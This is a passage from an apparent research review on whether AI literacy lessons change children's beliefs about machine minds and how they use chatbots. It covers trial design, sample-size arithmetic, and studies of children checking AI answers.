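Without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell whether the lesson changed children's answers between the two interviews. The children also spent hours with a likeable robot, got used to the questions and heard what their classmates thought. Any of these could change their answers even if they had not learned how the robot works.

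The missing comparison also makes it too easy to interpret a change as learning. In the PopBots study, fewer children chose the middle position after the lessons, and Williams and colleagues took this as a sign that the children could express their understanding better. In Druga and Ko's study, more children answered "maybe" afterwards, and the researchers suggested that the children were reasoning about machine intelligence at a higher level. Both interpretations are plausible, and the children in the two studies were of different ages. But neither change is much evidence of learning if researchers can count both greater certainty and greater doubt as progress.

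The three studies also used only one question for each quality, which is a much less reliable measure than several questions, especially with young children. PopBots and Druga and Ko's game each had five questions, and the Alexa workshop had eight. None of them asked whether the machine could be sad, frightened or in pain, and the closest question was "Does it care about me?" The studies therefore show how lessons affect children's ideas about machines' intelligence, learning and friendliness, but almost nothing about their ideas of machine experience. The questionnaire in the Italian trial asked about emotions, but the lessons did not cover them.

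Children may also give the answers they think their teachers want. In most of these studies, the teachers belonged to the team that asked the questions. The Alexa workshop shows that wanting to please teachers does not always move answers in the direction researchers predict. It could still have raised the ratings, since students who have spent a week with enthusiastic instructors may not want to criticize Alexa.

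Some lessons also invited children to think of the robot as having feelings. In Levy and Mioduser's first programming task, children had to teach the robot "to be afraid of the flashlight". In one of Spektor-Precel and Mioduser's tasks, the robot had to be polite by keeping off the black areas. Levy and Mioduser do not regard such talk as a mistake to correct. They follow the psychologist Edith Ackermann, who argued that a full understanding of a self-controlling machine combines explanations based on rules with explanations based on wants, because people can't tell from a list of rules what the machine is for. Anyone who agrees with Ackermann would not want a lesson to stop children from talking about what robots want, and would need another way to measure whether it had worked.

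All the studies tested children at the end of the course, and none seems to have tested them again later. The studies recorded what children said about machines but not how well the children used them, which other workshops have measured.

### How large a trial would have to be

Researchers designing a better study must first decide how small an effect they want to be able to detect. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread) would be modest but worthwhile. The average child who had the lesson would then attribute less to the machine than about 62 per cent of children who had not. One-off statements have produced much larger drops, but on questions that closely matched what the children had just heard. A smaller effect is more realistic after several weeks and on questions that the lesson did not rehearse.

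If researchers could assign children one by one, the number they would need in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of finding an effect that does not exist, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, researchers would need four times as many children to detect an effect half as large.

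But a teacher usually gives a lesson to a whole class, and children in the same class are not independent of each other. They share a teacher, hear each other's opinions and may all remember the day the robot fell off the table. The twenty-fifth child in a class therefore adds less information than a child from a new school would. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.1, then for classes of 25 the researchers must multiply the sample by

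1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4.

They would need 175 × 3.4 = 595 children in each group, or about 24 classes. Two groups would require about 48 classes and 1,200 children. The Israeli studies, PopBots, the Hong Kong curriculum, Druga and Ko's programme and the Alexa workshop included 245 children in total.

The 0.1 is an assumption, and the number of classes needed depends heavily on it. At 0.05, the trial would need 16 classes in each group, and at 0.2 it would need 41. Interviewing only ten children from each class would lower the multiplier to 1.9, so the trial would need 34 classes in each group but only 680 children to interview instead of 1,200. Also testing children before the lesson would cut the number of classes needed by about half if earlier and later scores had a correlation of 0.7, both for individual children and for class averages.

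The Turin trial had about 16 children per class after exclusions, which gives a multiplier of 2.5. By the same calculation, its 192 children provided about as much information as 77 independent ones. Before accounting for any precision gained from the first test, the trial could reliably have detected only effects of about 0.65 standard deviations or larger. The lessons could have had a worthwhile effect that the trial was unlikely to detect.

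Assigning children individually within each class would avoid the sample-size multiplier, and 350 children would be enough. The Dutch experiments on robots came close to that number. But individual assignment works better for a twelve-minute session than for a course, because children who have spent weeks programming a robot will talk about it to classmates who have not.

The comparison classes' activities matter as much as their number. If these classes have ordinary lessons, as in Turin, any difference could come from the other children spending time with a robot. The comparison classes should instead use the same robot for the same number of hours, perhaps to act out stories, without learning how it works. A third set of classes could learn how the robot works and also discuss whether it feels anything. This would test whether explaining the mechanism is enough, but would require another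 24 classes.

Someone who did not teach the course and does not know which classes took it should interview the children soon after it ends and again about two months later. The interviews should cover experience as well as agency, and include a machine that no class has used, since Jane's ideas about classroom robots did not extend to what she called real ones. The comparison classes can take the course after the last interviews.

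## Whether AI lessons change how children use conversational agents

Researchers judged the PopBots lessons, Druga and Ko's programme and the Alexa workshop by what children said about machines. Parents and teachers usually care more about how children use machines. They hope AI lessons will lead children to check a chatbot's answers, ask it clearer questions, tell it fewer private things and take some problems to a person instead.

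Researchers can observe how children use chatbots, for example by planting a mistake in a chatbot's reply and seeing whether the child catches it. A knowledge test is a poor substitute, because a child can know that chatbots make things up and still copy an answer into her homework. Asking children how they use chatbots is worse, since a child can easily say "I always check" even if she doesn't.

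### A two-hour workshop

The best evidence that a lesson can change how students use a chatbot comes from a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 students who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. All were in grades 8 and 9, typically ages 13 to 15.

The workshop explained how language models generate text, why their answers can be incomplete or wrong, and why students should not accept a reply just because it is fluent. The students discussed common faults in chatbot replies, then worked in small groups on prompts, the questions or instructions that a user types. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, and tried it. If the answer fell short, they revised the prompt or asked follow-up questions. The exercises did not use the science problems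 that came later.

Two days afterwards, the students had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The problems were on paper so that students couldn't paste them into the chatbot, and each came with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts left out something important, and the researchers did not tell the students this. For each problem, students used the suggested prompt or wrote their own, judged whether the reply was correct, could ask a follow-up question, and wrote an answer in their own words.

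| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average mark out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Multiplying the acceptance and follow-up figures gives a rough estimate that students accepted a poor prompt and asked no follow-up question about 48 per cent of the time without the workshop and 21 per cent with it. That is a large difference for two hours of teaching. But the researchers did not collect the chats, to protect students' privacy, so students reported their follow-up questions in a web questionnaire as they worked. Students who had recently been taught to ask follow-up questions had some reason to report asking them.

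The marks don't have this problem. GPT-4o marked the answers after the researchers compared its marking with human raters' on about a tenth of them. The workshop group's average was only about one mark higher (p = 0.040).

It is also unclear whether the workshop made students better at telling good prompts from poor ones. Workshop students accepted fewer of both. The drop was larger for poor prompts, but the difference between the drops was not statistically significant. The students do seem to have become better at rewriting prompts. When students without the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about four points lower out of 20 than when they kept it, a drop that workshop students did not show. Clerc and colleagues also report that workshop students judged replies more accurately, though this analysis covered only the prompts that students had accepted.

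The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science. Twenty-seven students attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were less keen than their classmates, their absence would have made the workshop group's results look better. One mark is about 0.3 standard deviations here, an effect too small for a study of this size to detect reliably. The students took the test two days after the workshop, so it doesn't show whether they still questioned the chatbot a month later.

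The students also filled in questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking habits. The AI questionnaire covered, for instance, whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and found its answers reliable. Scores on both questionnaires were almost unrelated to the students' marks (correlations of .01 and .04). The workshop barely changed the answers about AI, so an evaluation based on that questionnaire alone would have found almost no effect. However, nobody had validated the AI questionnaire for this age group, and it had no questions about whether a chatbot thinks or feels.

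### Reading that a machine makes mistakes

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short reading with 36 Estonian students aged 18 and 19. Some spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The others read only a general introduction. All the students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and decided whether to use it. Four of the solutions were wrong.

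Students who had read the full text accepted 49 per cent of the wrong solutions, compared with 56 per cent in the other group, which was not a significant difference. But they rejected 37 per cent of the correct solutions, compared with 19 per cent, which was significant (p = 0.025). The text seems to have made students warier of ChatGPT in general without helping them to see when it was wrong. In one puzzle, ChatGPT gave an object's weight as minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted the answer.

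Puppart and Aru doubt that general wariness explains the result, because it should also have reduced acceptance of the wrong solutions. It may have done so, since acceptance of them fell by seven percentage points, but the study was too small to distinguish that fall from chance. The students were also older than those in the French study and could not question ChatGPT further, so the two studies do not show that practice works better than reading. They do show why researchers need to include correct answers as well as wrong ones, since a student who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

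A shorter warning unexpectedly increased help-seeking. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, observed 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo practising algebra with a tutoring program in which a cartoon fox named Maddox gave hints. A randomly chosen group read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance, while the rest were told only to read his messages carefully.

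The program logged what the students did, so this result does not rely on self-reports. Students who had read the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group, but made about as many errors and took about as long. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted more hints to clarify the guidance, or become more aware of their own uncertainty. But asking Maddox for more help is not the same as checking what he says. His hints came from fixed rules and were never wrong, so the experiment could not show whether the warning would help students catch a mistake.

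### Larger randomised trials

Two trials assigned younger students at random, but neither offers clear evidence about behaviour. *Fostering Elementary Students' AI Literacy in a Learning Environment*, a conference abstract, reports on 145 fifth-graders. Some worked together with generative AI for three weeks, while a comparison group used no technology. Of the four outcomes measured (awareness, usage, evaluation and ethics), the AI group improved more only on usage. The abstract does not specify whether usage was observed or self-reported.

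Scores for awareness and evaluation rose in the AI group, but no higher than in the comparison group. A pre/post study of the same three weeks, with no comparison group, would have counted both gains as successes. Evaluation is the area closest to checking a chatbot's answers, so this result is disappointing for anyone who hopes children will learn to check answers just by using AI under supervision.

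*Promoting Middle School Students' Ethical Awareness of AI* describes a much larger trial, with 1,500 students in urban China. It is a cluster randomised trial, which assigns whole groups of students, such as classes, instead of individuals. The trial measures students' ethical awareness of AI after a school workshop, so even a good result would not show whether they use chatbots differently. The abstract gives only preliminary findings that the principal and students see a need for such workshops, with no estimate of the workshops' effect.

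*Cultivating Agency in the AI Era* (2026) registers another Chinese trial that could tell us more. It involves about 3,000 seventh- and eighth-graders, whose regular teachers give a 45-minute lesson to half the classes. The lesson covers what AI can and cannot do, and strengths such as empathy and creativity that it presents as uniquely human. The students then do tasks in which they can earn tokens for school supplies by performing well. The researchers record whether they check facts in AI-generated text, ask for reasons when an AI gives a direct answer, and explain the context when they write a prompt.

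The plan also includes a test three months later, which the French study lacked. With 60 classes of 50 and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the trial could detect an effect of about 0.25 standard deviations. But the registration is inconsistent. It gives 60 classes in one place and 25 per group in another, where it also calls the lesson an "anti-fraud" module. The trial was due to end in July 2026, and the researchers do not seem to have published results.

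### Watching a system fail

A teacher can let children catch AI making mistakes instead of telling them that it does. Aayushi Dangol, who led the study of AI toys, helped design a web game called AI Puzzlers for this purpose. *AI just keeps guessing* first described the game, and Dangol (2026) gives a fuller account in *Designing Interactive AI Literacy Systems that Support Children's Critical and Reflective Engagement*.

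Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The child works out the rule and applies it to a new grid, then asks GPT-4o to solve the same puzzle or explain its solution. Children who cannot yet read well can still see that the AI has got it wrong, because they already know the answer and the result is a picture. In another mode, children type hints and watch what the AI does with them.

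Twenty-one children aged six to eleven played in small groups in two 90-minute sessions. After seeing the AI fail, they began to check its explanations as well as its pictures. According to one GPT-4o explanation, keeping the corners of a grid white had made a teal frame. A girl named Noa pointed out that a frame would need teal corners. A boy named Juno kept clicking the answer button and noticed that the answer changed every time.

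In the second session, the children rewrote their hints when the AI misunderstood them. One group started with "Make a pattern of the colors and gray". They added that the colours should alternate, then that the background should be white, and finally named every colour. The AI came close but never got the pattern quite right, and Ivy told it, "I am so done with you, AI."

The children were checking answers and asking better questions, which is what AI lessons are supposed to teach. But they did so in a game designed to encourage it, with adults beside them and puzzles they could solve themselves. Dangol writes that the study did not assess whether the children would do the same with other AI systems. A child who asks a chatbot about the causes of the First World War usually doesn't already know the answer. The game also depends on the AI failing, and newer models solve most puzzles of this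 kind.

The workshop in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* shows how much children's trust in ChatGPT depends on whether they can check its answers. The 26 girls had just discussed bias in ChatGPT's output when they began the guessing game, yet they judged ChatGPT's three wrong answers to be right 59 per cent of the time. One wrong answer was the product of two five-digit numbers. In one of the two groups, some girls worked out the product themselves and others copied them, and 36 per cent of the group thought ChatGPT was right. In the other group, where very few tried the calculation, 67 per cent did. Another wrong answer was a list of scientific papers, which the girls couldn't check by calculation, and about half of them believed it.

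Jason Pohl, writing for UC Berkeley, describes experiments outside AI by Evan Orticio and others, in which children who had seen claims they could tell were false checked new claims more diligently. Orticio cautions that checking was very simple in these experiments and "in real life, fact-checking is actually very hard". Judith Danovitch, who was not involved, told Scientific American that it is not yet known whether the effects last or extend to other subjects.

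### Telling a chatbot less and turning to a person

None of these lessons dealt with what children confide in a chatbot, and none was evaluated on whether children took a problem to a person instead. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions about teenagers' relationships with AI companions, suggests why such a lesson would be difficult. A teenager may turn to a companion at two in the morning because it answers at once and in private, when telling another person seems impossible. A lesson on how language models work would not change these reasons.

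The skills taught in the French workshop might even work against this goal. A student who has learned to give a chatbot more context when its reply is too general will get better help with her science homework, but if she does the same when she asks about a quarrel with her parents, she will tell it more about her family. Researchers who measured only how detailed her prompts were would count this as progress.

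Researchers could run two tests before and after a lesson. They could count how many children tell a chatbot a harmless secret, and they could repeat the choice between a parent and ChatGPT that Astor and colleagues offered. The second test would at least show whether a lesson changes whom children consult about a classmate who puzzles them.

### From lesson to belief to behaviour

Many people who want schools to teach that machines have no minds assume that the lesson will change what children believe about the machine, and that the changed belief will make them use it more carefully. To test this, researchers need to measure the same children's beliefs about the machine and their behaviour before and after a lesson. No published study seems to have done this.

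Several studies cover part of the path from AI lessons to children's ideas about machine minds to their use of chatbots. Clerc and colleagues gave a lesson and measured how students used a chatbot, but not whether they thought it had a mind. Kim and colleagues measured attributions and conversation in the same children and found no link between them, but gave no lesson. In the AI Puzzlers sessions, children talked about the AI's mind while they were learning to check its answers. One boy, Zayn, decided that "AI doesn't have the same mind as us", and a girl named Leila called it "the internet's mind". But the researchers did not ask every child about this, or ask before the game began. These children also seem to have concluded that the AI has a different sort of mind rather than no mind.

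If one study shows that a lesson leads students to attribute less of a mind to chatbots, and another shows that a lesson leads students to check chatbots' replies more, it isn't safe to conclude that the first change causes the second. The students may be checking more because they practised checking. In the French workshop, students practised judging replies and revising prompts, which a student can do while still thinking that the chatbot understands her, just as people check their colleagues' work without doubting that their colleagues have minds.

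*Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment, gives another reason for caution. Twelve children aged eight to ten played a biology game with an AI that gave partly wrong suggestions, which they could accept, question or check by looking for evidence. The AI talked like a friendly partner to some children and like a tool to others. All four children with the partner questioned it, though they should have accepted more if a humanlike manner made children more trusting. Four children are too few to establish much, and the game may have encouraged doubt by offering it as an option. These four also rated the AI only slightly higher as a partner than the children with the tool did, so its manner may hardly have changed how they saw it.

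Even if both links in the chain hold, the effect at the end could be very small. Suppose that a lesson lowers attributions by 0.3 standard deviations, and that lowering attributions by one standard deviation raises checking by 0.3. The lesson would then raise checking, by way of belief, by

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 standard deviations.

A trial would need more than 1,900 individually assigned children in each group to detect an effect that small, and far more if it assigned whole classes.

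A better design would separate the two ways a lesson could work. Some classes would only learn that a chatbot does not feel or understand as people do. Others would only practise checking its answers and rewriting prompts. A third group would do both, and a fourth neither. Before the lessons and again some weeks later, every child would answer the same questions about the chatbot's mind, then use it for schoolwork while the researchers logged what they did.

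If children's beliefs about a chatbot's mind affect how they use it, those who only discussed its mind should check its answers more often, and those whose beliefs did not change should use it as before. If the children who discussed it now say it has no mind but use it the same way, the lesson has changed only what they say about it. The practice classes would show whether children can learn to use a chatbot carefully while still thinking that it likes them.
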